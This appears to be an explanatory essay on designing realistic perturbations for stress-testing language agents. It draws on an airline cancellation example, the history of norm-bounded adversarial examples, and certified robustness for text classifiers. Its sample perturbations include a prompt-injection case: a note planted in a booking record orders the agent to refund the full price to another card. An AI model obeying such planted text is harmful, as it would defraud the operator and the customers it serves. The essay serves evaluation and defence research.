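# Choosing realistic perturbations for stress testing language agents

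## What does it mean to perturb a language agent?

A language agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is any software the model can operate by writing a request, such as a flight database, a search engine or a payment service. Companies use these agents to change code, manage databases and answer customers. A stress test is one way to find out how an agent performs when conditions are messy. The tester runs a set of tasks as written, runs them again after changing something the agent receives, and compares the two success rates. Each deliberate change is called a perturbation.

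*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses "stress test" for any evaluation that probes a model with specially designed inputs. Some stress tests compare average performance on a new dataset. Others, which the paper calls contrastive, check how the model's output on individual cases changes when one thing about the case changes. Most stress tests of agents are contrastive and give the agent the same task twice, once clean and once perturbed.

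### The agent loop and its grader

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's customer service agent, "Please cancel my booking. Refund it only if my fare allows." The model reads this together with the airline's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then writes a tool call requesting the booking record. The model only produces text, so ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model has in front of it when it produces the next step. The record shows a basic fare bought three weeks earlier. The model looks up the fare rules, which allow no refund on basic fares after the first 24 hours. It then calls the cancellation tool, reads the confirmation, and tells the customer that the booking is cancelled and no money is due. Each later step depended on what earlier steps had added to the context, so misreading the fare early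 on would have led to a wrong refund.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a grader, usually a program, that marks each attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, separates the transcript (everything the agent wrote, called and read) from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The airline tasks of τ²-bench, a widely used customer service benchmark, are graded by outcome. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses them, the grader replays the correct actions on a fresh copy of the reservations database, and the agent's copy must end in exactly the same state. The agent must also have told the customer every fact the case requires. For the cancellation above, the grader would check that the booking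 was cancelled, that no refund was issued, and that the agent told the customer none is due. Complying with policy along the way doesn't affect the score, so an agent that met these conditions but forgot to check the customer's identity would still pass.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines a task as four parts: a written description, an initial state, a set of tools, and a verifier that compares the final state with the initial one. A perturbation changes any of the first three parts, or the messages that pass between them and the agent. It normally leaves the verifier unchanged, and this causes much of the trouble, because the verifier's answer key then has to fit a task that its author never saw.

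### Where a change can enter

Information reaches the agent through five channels:

- the user's message;
- standing instructions and policies;
- context carried over from earlier conversation or from memory;
- the descriptions of the tools;
- the results that the tools return.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) perturbs all of these channels except tool results, one at a time. It removes information that the task needs, adds irrelevant material, or replaces something true with something false. Gupta perturbed the user's message and the tool results instead. A tool description normally stays the same for the whole attempt, whereas results arrive as the agent works, and a bad result may not look bad. *Bench2Robust* (2026) lists six obvious tool failures, such as a timeout or a server error, and three that silently alter the data.

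Channels also differ in authority. The customer decides whether to give up the booking, and the airline's policy determines whether the fare is refundable. A remark in the booking record determines neither, even though the model receives all three as text. Moving a sentence from one channel to another can therefore change what the agent should do.

### Five changes to one cancellation

A failure on a perturbed task counts against the agent only if the task is still valid and solvable. A task is valid if its correct outcome is still the one its grader expects, and solvable if at least one course of action still leads to success. Xu and colleagues had a second language model check every edited task for both properties and told it to reject any edit that made a different answer correct. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also requires solvability, because otherwise a failure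 could come from a broken task rather than a fragile agent.

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong even before anyone perturbs its tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did. Its guide recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a known answer that passes the grader, to prove that the task is solvable. It is worth doing this again after a perturbation to prove that the changed task is solvable too.

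Here are five changes to the cancellation task, with the two questions a tester should put to each.

| Change | Channel | Is the right outcome still the same? | Could it happen in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need to cancel my trip. Only give me the money back if the ticket permits it." | User message | Yes | Yes, all the time |
| "I need to cancel my trip and get the money back." | User message | No, the request leaves it open | Yes, all the time |
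| The cancellation tool times out after the cancellation has gone through | Tool result | Yes | Yes |
| An outdated policy in the context allows refunds on basic fares for 30 days | Carried-over context | Yes, if the current policy is still within reach | Yes |
| A note in the booking record orders the agent to refund the full price to another card | Tool result | Yes | Yes, if an outsider can write in that field |

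Dropping the condition changes the task, even though the fare rules forbid the refund whether or not the customer mentions them. The original customer wanted the booking cancelled in either case. The new one has asked for a cancellation and a refund together, and may prefer to keep the seat on learning that no refund is available. A sensible agent would explain the rule and ask. If the simulated customer then decides not to cancel, the correct final state is an intact booking, and a grader that still requires a cancelled one will wrongly fail the agent. (If only the request, and not the fare policy, had ruled out the refund, dropping the condition would have made the refund correct.) Xu and colleagues had a related problem when they deleted information that a task needed. They changed the grading so that the agent had to ask for the missing information before a simulated user supplied it.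 The same change would make the shortened request a usable test, but it would test whether the agent asks before acting, not whether it understands unusual wording.

After a timeout, the agent cannot see whether its request took effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built pairs of faults that look identical to the agent. In one, the service never carried out the request, and in the other, it did but the reply was lost. In both cases, the agent should check the current state first. If the booking is still open, it should try again, and if the booking is gone, it should leave things alone and tell the customer so. This situation is ordinary enough that a draft internet standard, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2024), starts from it, describing a client that doesn't know after a timeout whether the change took effect or whether it can safely retry. The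 perturbed airline task stays solvable as long as some tool lets the agent look up the booking. One of Li's simulated services has no such lookup, so the agent cannot check the state there.

The outdated policy resembles a case in the introduction to *AgentPerturb*, in which an old document leads a service agent to approve a refund that current rules prohibit. The airline's current rule still determines the right outcome, but the tester decides whether the agent can discover that rule. If the old page carries a date, or a tool returns the current version, the agent can notice the conflict. If the tester overwrites the only copy of the current rule, an agent that pays the refund has followed the rules it had, and marking it wrong measures nothing about the agent. Xu and colleagues therefore require that the agent be able to detect or repair false information during the attempt.

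A tester might also want unsolvable tasks, where the agent should hand the case to a human. *Bench2Robust* includes such tasks but uses them only for training, because the graders it builds on give no credit for them.

The hostile note is an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants text where the agent will read it as data, hoping the agent will obey it as an instruction. The correct outcome stays the same because the note's author has no authority over refunds. Whether this could happen depends on who can write in the booking system's remarks field. Any stranger could plant a note if passengers can write there, but if only staff can, the attack would require a dishonest employee or a break-in.

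### Average case and worst case

The changes a tester decides to allow form a perturbation set. Assigning each change a probability, to represent how often it occurs, turns the set into a perturbation distribution. The set and the distribution support different measures of robustness.

Write $s(p(t))$ for the probability that the agent succeeds at task $t$ after perturbation $p$. It is a probability because the same agent on the same task can succeed one day and fail the next. Average-case robustness is an expectation over a distribution $D$:

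$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\,[\,s(p(t))\,]$$

In words: pick a task, pick a change as often as $D$ says it occurs, and ask how often the agent succeeds. Worst-case robustness is a minimum over a set $S$:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\min_{p \in S}\, s(p(t))\Big]$$

In words: for each task, find the allowed change that hurts most, and ask how often the agent succeeds against that one.

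Both follow formulas for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). One formula averages over corruptions such as fog and blur. The other takes a minimum over a norm ball, which is the set of all inputs within a fixed numerical distance of the original. The paper writes this minimum outside the average over images. Read literally, this applies one worst change to all the images. The version above chooses the worst change separately for each task, as an opponent would, so its value can only be equal or lower.

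Average-case and worst-case robustness can differ widely. Suppose a hypothetical airline agent succeeds 98% of the time when customers reword the request, and 60% of the time when a timeout hides a completed cancellation. If the timeout occurs in one conversation in a hundred, average-case robustness is 97.6%. If the tester injects it into one in five, the average drops to 90.4%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The worst case is 60% in both tests.

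It is easy to pick that number without noticing. Hendrycks and Dietterich define their weights as approximations of real-world frequency, but their benchmark's headline score adjusts for difficulty and then weights 15 corruption types equally. Equal weights imply a distribution in which every type is equally common, which is unlikely to be true of snow and JPEG compression in anyone's photographs.

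Either measure still needs to be compared with the clean score, which can be done in more than one way. Rabanser and colleagues divide perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy and cap the result at 1. Xu and colleagues report the loss as a percentage of the clean score. Averaged over ten models, scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on their office-work tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on their software-tool tasks. The office-work loss was more than twice as large in points (15.3 against 6.6), but the software-tool loss was larger as a percentage of the clean score (26.4% against 21.8%). Xu and colleagues rely on the percentages here because one benchmark awards partial credit and the other does not.

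### Three meanings of "realistic"

Nearly every paper that stress tests agents calls its perturbations realistic, but the word can mean at least three things: that a change can happen, that it happens often, or that someone would make it on purpose.

Evidence for one of these is rarely evidence for another. Gupta gives each type of tool fault a real-world source, such as a latency spike for a timeout or a suspended account for a hard rate limit. This shows that the faults can happen, but not whether an airline would see one a day or one a year. Rabanser and colleagues limit their study to "natural variation and incidental faults" and exclude attacks, so their scores don't measure how agents respond to the hostile note.

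*AgentNoiseBench* shows how a single test can mix these meanings. Wang and colleagues used manual labelling and frequency counts on large logs of real conversations between users and agents to find kinds of noise that were both common and harmful to performance. These kinds of noise are realistic in the sense that they happen often. A language model then wrote the perturbations, with its instructions tuned to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent while keeping the tasks solvable. Ambiguous requests may well be common, but ordinary customers' requests aren't selected for the harm they do. The resulting drop in score therefore doesn't estimate what an operator would lose in a normal week. It also isn't a true worst case for most of the agents tested, since the tuning targeted a different one.

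In the airline example, customers constantly reword requests. Replies are lost at some rate, which the airline could in principle measure from its logs. But the frequency of hostile notes depends on how well they work, because a passenger who discovers that a certain sentence produces refunds will use it again and tell others. A tester who weights hostile notes by last year's count will therefore get the risk wrong.

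Someone therefore has to decide which changes belong in the set and, for an average, how probable each one is. For images, researchers could at least define the set by a distance and argue about whether it was the right one. The two rewordings of the cancellation request differ by a few words, but one of them changes what the agent should do. The question is whether any bound on paraphrases, tool failures and changes of context can do for language agents what the norm ball was meant to do for images. If not, researchers need another way to justify their choice of perturbations, and they need to make clear what they can claim about the deployed agent from a score based on that choice.

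## What did the argument over norm-bounded adversarial examples establish?

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too faint for people to notice could make a good image classifier (a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) choose the wrong label. Researchers have since written thousands of papers about these altered pictures, which Szegedy and colleagues called adversarial examples. Most of the papers assume an opponent who can alter an image only within a norm ball, which is a fixed limit on the size of the change. Critics asked what real opponent would be limited in this way. The argument that followed is the closest precedent for choosing perturbations to test language agents, because it was also about which changes to allow and what the resulting score would mean.

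### The rules, step by step

An attack begins with an image $x$ that the classifier correctly labels $y$. The image is a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel, usually from 0 for dark to 255 for bright. The opponent adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of the same length, whose size must not exceed a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size, and $p$ identifies which norm. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many numbers changed, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. Most image papers use $\ell_\infty$. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8, the opponent can change every pixel by up to 8.

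Within that limit, the opponent looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier loses confidence in the right label:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Nobody can try every perturbation, so the usual attack works in small steps. Each step starts from the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack moves each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, then trims any change that has gone past $\epsilon$ (the "proj" below):

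$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x+\delta^{t-1},\, y))\big)$$

The score is the share of test images that the classifier $f$ still labels correctly after the attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x+\delta_{\text{adv}}) = y)\big]$$

An invented classifier takes only four grey pixels as input. It adds the values of the first and third, subtracts those of the second and fourth, and then subtracts 80. It outputs "cat" if the result is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The limit is 8 and the step size is 2.

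| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 20 | Cat |
| Step 1 | 98 | 152 | 198 | 52 | 12 | Cat |
| Step 2 | 96 | 154 | 196 | 54 | 4 | Cat |
| Step 3 | 94 | 156 | 194 | 56 | −4 | Dog |
| Step 4 | 92 | 158 | 192 | 58 | −12 | Dog |

The label flips at the third step, and the fourth reaches the limit. Random noise of the same size would rarely flip it. If each pixel moved up or down by 8 at random, only one of the 16 possible combinations would turn the cat into a dog. The gap widens with more pixels because, in a classifier this simple, the effect of coordinated changes grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of random changes grows only with its square root.

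Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, applied these rules to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used the customary limit of 8/255, the same 8 rescaled so that full brightness is 1. The best classifiers label almost all the unaltered test images correctly. Under attack, the team's strongest model got 73.71% right, a record at the time.

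Robust accuracy is a version of the worst-case robustness defined earlier, with the norm ball as the perturbation set and a search in place of the true minimum. Because the search can miss the most damaging perturbation, the reported score is an upper limit on the real one, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

### Why the rules spread

A norm ball makes a claim of robustness precise enough to refute. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) asked every paper that proposes a defence to state a threat model, which sets out what the opponent wants, knows and can change. Without one, they argued, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivially false. A norm and its limit concisely define what the opponent can change. Two groups that use the same limit on the same images can also compare their results directly,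 and *RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard on this basis.

The rules were also meant to keep the right answer unchanged. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture to security researchers, Goodfellow (2018) explained that testing a classifier on unusual images requires a correct label for each one, and that paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If a new image is close enough to a labeled one, the researcher can copy the label. Goodfellow therefore wanted $\epsilon$ to be as large as possible while still preserving the class, and he called it a misconception that the changes were supposed to be imperceptible. In the terms used for agents, the ball guaranteed validity without the expense of labeling each new image.

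Searching for the worst case can also expose failures that sampling would miss. Carlini and colleagues gave the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching any failure. If a capable opponent tries to cause a failure and can't, one is unlikely to happen by chance.

### The search for a real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for situations that matched the security claims in these papers. They found well over fifty recent papers on defences that followed the standard rules, and hardly any that discussed a real system at length. They then sorted attackers by the inputs each is free to submit.

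| Action space | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original | None that the team found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
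| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The critique centered on the empty place in the first row. The standard rules most closely match an indistinguishable perturbation, but the team could not find a product or service whose attackers were limited to such changes. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but one who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one. For example, someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will put up with it.

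The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Another paper's example was a subtly altered licence plate that defeats traffic cameras, but a misread plate would only send the photograph to a human reviewer.

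Even if an attacker did need to go unnoticed, a norm would be the wrong measure. People barely notice when an image shifts one pixel to the side, but the norm of the change can be huge. For example, the shift turns a row of alternating black and white pixels from 0, 255, 0, 255 into 255, 0, 255, 0, which changes every pixel by the maximum possible amount.

To show what a less restricted attacker could do, the team tested a well-known defence for handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within its own norm ball. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. In a second test, they drew a line across the image at a random place and angle. This required no access to the classifier's internals, and the median number of tries before an error was six. They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified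 images until one is misclassified. Many of the defences they reviewed made this attack easier by increasing errors on unmodified images.

### What the defenders of norm balls replied

Goodfellow co-wrote that critique and agreed with much of it. One of his lecture slides was titled "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball". He called norm balls a "toy game" and compared them to the fruit flies that geneticists study. He defended the game as clear and surprisingly hard to win, which made it useful for basic research whether or not real attackers would play it.

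He did object to the way his co-authors used ordinary test errors, and the paper printed his dissent. They had argued that a defence which makes more mistakes on ordinary images should count as less secure. Goodfellow replied that attackers care about which mistakes are easy to find and repeat. The right trade-off depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defended model loses $c$ points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $g$ points on attacked ones. It is the better choice only if the share of attacked inputs is above

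$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

In his lecture, Goodfellow put this break-even point at about 7.1% for one pair of photograph classifiers. He added that a smarter attack would change the figure. The estimate also assumes that attackers target both models equally, although they may prefer the weaker one.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues argued more modestly that a model that fails against attacks inside a norm ball would almost certainly fail in realistic settings too. They accepted that surviving those attacks doesn't show that a model would survive realistic ones. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise defended norm-bounded robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They added that the ideal alternative isn't available because nobody can formally define similarity in meaning.

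This argument depends on whether a realistic opponent can make the changes in the ball. Someone who uploads a pirated video can set every pixel, so they could exploit a filter that fails inside the ball. Someone who puts tape on a stop sign can't set every pixel that a car's camera records. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they summarise the case against norm balls, which represent the opponent as both too weak and too strong. Real opponents may make large changes, and many can't choose every number in the input.

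Failures can also matter when no attacker would exploit them. In a talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a cat that a classifier labelled as guacamole after a tiny change. He said that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole and that this was "not a real threat". But the mistake shows that the classifier works very differently from a person, and the same weakness may matter elsewhere.

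### When the right answer changes inside the ball

Some of the best-known tests allowed perturbations that changed the true label, despite the promise to preserve it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. People saw a 5, but a classifier built to ignore changes of that size still labeled it a 3, which the standard rules count as a success.

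Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier whose designers had proved that, on at least 87% of test digits, no change within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) could shift it from the original label. The team made 100 altered digits within that limit with an automated method and another 50 by hand, and showed a sample to 40 people. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the automated images. The proof was correct, but the changes had often altered which digit people saw, so the classifier agreed with people on only 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones.

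Training classifiers for more robustness made them less likely to match people's labels when a change to an image altered what people saw in it. On images that people labeled differently after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary classifier gave the new label 33% of the time, while a classifier trained to withstand changes of that size never did.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that the ideal measure of distance between images would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. It would have to place every image with the same label closer to the original than any image with a different label. Anyone with such a measure could label a new image without error by finding the nearest labelled example. The proof isn't specific to pixels, so bounding paraphrases by distance alone is likely to run into the same difficulty. It doesn't rule out a rougher measure that works well enough for a particular test.

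The digits' pixels could change by up to 40% of the full brightness range. The limit for photographs is much smaller, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that it doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Their best model mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 then tried to label those images, and on this evidence the team judged 727 of them invalid, either because the image had become unclear or because it now clearly showed something other than its original label. The exact number is uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the team, but it suggests that more than a quarter of the model's apparent failures were faults in the test.

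### Defences that did not survive a better search

Most published defences also turned out to be much weaker than first reported. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 whose scores fell sharply under later attacks by just three researchers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked 13 more from leading conferences and at least partly broke all of them.

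By then nearly every new defence came with tests against adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Many authors had instead reused attacks that had beaten an earlier defence. Techniques that were already well known broke the 13 defences, so their authors could have found the weaknesses themselves. Each defence needed an attack suited to it, and no single method would have beaten them all.

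Gilmer and colleagues proposed catching some of these errors by looking for what they called hardness inversion, where a defence scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. An attacker who can see inside the model can always ignore that knowledge and do whatever an outsider would do. If the reported accuracy is higher against the insider, the insider's search must have failed, perhaps because the gradient was misleading or the search got stuck.

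Carlini demonstrated an extreme case in his talk. A defence from a leading security conference classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, but on the sample he tried, its accuracy rose to 100% under the authors' own attack, so the attack was clearly not working. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy dropped to 5%.

When researchers test a defence with several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the defence as beaten on an image if any of the attacks succeeds there. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 30% of images, with no overlap. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an opponent who can use both would reduce it to 40%.

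### From images to language models

By 2025, several of the people who had broken image defences worried that research on language models would repeat the pattern in a worse form. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argued that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. Carlini co-wrote the paper, which ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published in 2026.

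Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. For images, the norm ball was a necessary but insufficient test that at least allowed fair comparisons. Jailbreak research has no accepted equivalent, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, however the request is worded. The attacker can therefore write anything. The evaluator also has to decide whether a free-form answer is harmful, often by using another language model.

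Stress tests of agents combine features of both problems. As with images, the correct outcome depends on the input. Swapping a cancellation for a change of date proves nothing about an airline agent, because the agent should respond differently, just as a classifier should when a cat is swapped for a dog. The tester therefore needs to limit the changes, but can't take a limit from the research on jailbreaks. Grading can be much easier than for jailbreaks, though, since a program can often check the outcome. Rando and colleagues make a similar point about prompt injection, where a tester can check whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. They add that realistic test environments take a lot of work to build and that there is still no limit on what the attacker can write.

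In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the move from images to language also removed an easy way to check an evaluation. With images, an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture. If it fails, something is wrong with the evaluation. Automated attacks on language models often failed even with no limit, while human experts attacking the same models succeeded. A failed automated attack was therefore weak evidence of safety.

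Carlini had drawn the same contrast in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. He acknowledged that text might still be easier to defend, since it has far fewer possible inputs than an image.

The old pattern appears to have continued. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models with attacks designed for each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

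Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the field looks stuck only because it has moved from toy problems to real security problems. Newer models do seem harder to attack. They reply that this is mostly progress against typical attacks, and that the worst case has barely improved. They would like some researchers to return to small, formal problems, such as attacks limited to a prefix of fixed length. Gilmer and colleagues asked instead for more realistic attackers in 2018, but both papers accept that toy problems are good for science and that realistic attackers are necessary for security. Both also ask authors to make clear which of the two they are studying.

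### What testers of agents can take from this

A tester who makes a security claim should name the attacker. For the hostile note in the airline example, the attacker might be a passenger who can write in the remarks field, wants an undeserved refund and can try again with every booking. A tester who can't name anyone with that access should instead present the result as a study of how the agent handles odd text. Stating a threat model also protects the tester from unfair criticism. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated limits doesn't refute a defence, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. Similarly, an agent's failure after a timeout doesn't disprove a claim about how it handles reworded requests.

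The tester also has to check that each perturbation preserves the correct answer, whether the agent passes or fails. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the failures, and their model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% after they removed the images they judged invalid. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a model passes because it ignored a change that should have altered its answer. An airline agent could make this error on the cancellation request that drops the customer's condition. If it cancels without asking, it may still reach the final state in the old answer key. Reviewing only the failed runs would miss this. It is better to have someone work out the correct outcome of each perturbed task, or of a random sample, before seeing what the agent did.

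Any worst-case score should be reported with how many perturbations the tester tried on each task, who or what wrote them, and whether they were adapted to the agent. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe two models, one that fails on the first attempt and one that fails only on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have a 100% failure rate, though the second takes ten times as many attempts to break. Testers can also easily check for hardness inversion. Adding perturbations to a set can't raise the true worst-case score, so if the measured score goes up, either the search was poor or the agent's results vary too much between runs for the number of trials.

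Finally, a convenient metric can replace the goal. Goodfellow had hoped that methods that won the toy game would also work on inputs that are hard to label. By 2018 he called the outcome disappointing, because the best results came from training directly on the measure, and the gains didn't extend beyond the norm ball. Some defended models failed as soon as the attacker switched to a different norm. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent on thousands of machine-written rewordings could get a high score on rewordings from the same generator but little improvement with actual customers. The developer can check for this by keeping some kinds of perturbation out of training and using them only for the test.

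## Can a paraphrase be kept within a bound?

With images, a tester can measure a change in pixels and reject it if it exceeds a limit. A tester who rewords requests for an agent needs a limit that allows phrasings customers really use and excludes those that change what the agent should do. Gilmer and colleagues called changes that meet the second condition content-preserving, but there is no unit for measuring how much a rewording changes the content.

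Researchers have tried to bound paraphrases by counting edits, listing permitted synonyms, comparing sentence embeddings, and asking people or a language model to judge them. All of these methods can fail on a request from a customer who wants a booking cancelled, and refunded only if the fare allows it. Each pair below loses or shifts the refund condition and could still pass.

| Bound | What it measures | A pair it could wrongly accept |
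|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How many words differ | "Please cancel my booking. Refund it only if my fare allows." / "Please cancel my booking. Refund it." |
| Synonym list | Whether each new word is on the old word's list | "Refund it, provided that my fare allows it." / "Refund it, given that my fare allows it." |
| Embedding similarity | The angle between two lists of numbers | "I need to cancel my trip. Only give me the money back if the ticket permits it." / "I need to cancel my trip and get the money back." |
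| Human judgement | Whether people agree that the meaning is the same | "Please cancel my booking. Refund it only if my fare allows." / "Please cancel my booking and refund it." |
| Language model as judge | A model's answer to the same question | "Cancel my booking. Refund it only if my fare allows." / "Cancel and refund my booking if my fare allows." |

In the synonym pair, "provided" and "given" can both mean "supplied", so a synonym list could easily contain the swap. Here it turns a condition into a statement that the fare does allow a refund. A person might accept the fourth pair, assuming that no airline refunds more than the fare allows. In the last pair, the condition may now apply to the cancellation as well.

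### Counting edits and comparing vectors

Edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The harmful version, which cuts "only if my fare allows," is five deletions away from the original. The harmless version from earlier, "I need to cancel my trip. Only give me the money back if the ticket permits it," is 14 edits away, so any limit that allows it also allows the harmful one. A limit of four would exclude both, along with most of what real customers write.

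Embedding similarity is an attempt to measure meaning directly. A model converts each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with related meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Both requests in the table's embedding row are about cancelling a trip and getting money back, so their vectors are probably close. In a longer message, one missing condition would move the vector even less. A better embedding might help, but the proof by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues suggests that a perfect embedding would be as hard to build as a perfect judge of the task.

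### What a synonym list can prove

A fixed list of permitted swaps is useful because it can support a proof. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained small text classifiers and proved that on most test examples no permitted combination of swaps could change the answer. One task was to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Each word had up to eight permitted replacements, drawn from a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms together and opposites apart. A separate language model ruled out swaps that made the text much less probable. Because an attacker could swap every word at once, the median review had $10^{31}$ permitted versions.

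There are too many combinations of word substitutions to test one by one, but a method called interval bound propagation covers them all at once. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. The review contains "made" (0), which may become "delivered" (−1); "best" (4), which may become "better" (3); and "films" (0), which may become "movies" (−1). There are eight possible versions. Adding the lowest score available for each word gives −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so all eight are positive. For a review of 100 words with two options each, 100 such lookups would check about $10^{30}$ versions.

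Real classifiers represent each word as a vector. The method takes the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the permitted words, which define a box containing all their vectors. It then calculates the lowest and highest values each layer of the network could produce from that box, up to the final score. If even the worst final score gives the right label, the method certifies the example.

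The box also contains points that match no word. If "best" were (1, 3) and "better" were (3, 1), the box would include (3, 3). An error at that point would block the certificate even though no permitted sentence produces that point. A certificate therefore proves robustness, but a model without one may still be robust.

Jia and colleagues' best film-review classifier was provably right on every permitted version of 74.2% of 1,000 sampled reviews. A search for damaging swaps lowered its accuracy to 75.0%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures. The same search lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier of the same design to 7.9%. On unaltered reviews, however, the protected classifier was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 81% against 89%. Computing the certificates took five seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

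The proof does not show whether the list itself is sound. Jia and colleagues considered treating words as identical if a chain of neighbours connected them, but this would have put 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including both "good" and "terrible", in a single group. They avoided such drift by allowing each word in the original sentence to be swapped only once.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same method to single characters as well as words. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the method's intervals grow exponentially with network depth and became too loose to use on BERT, a much deeper language model. The 2022 paper's own method, which works differently, certified 76.45% of film reviews, but only against word swaps.

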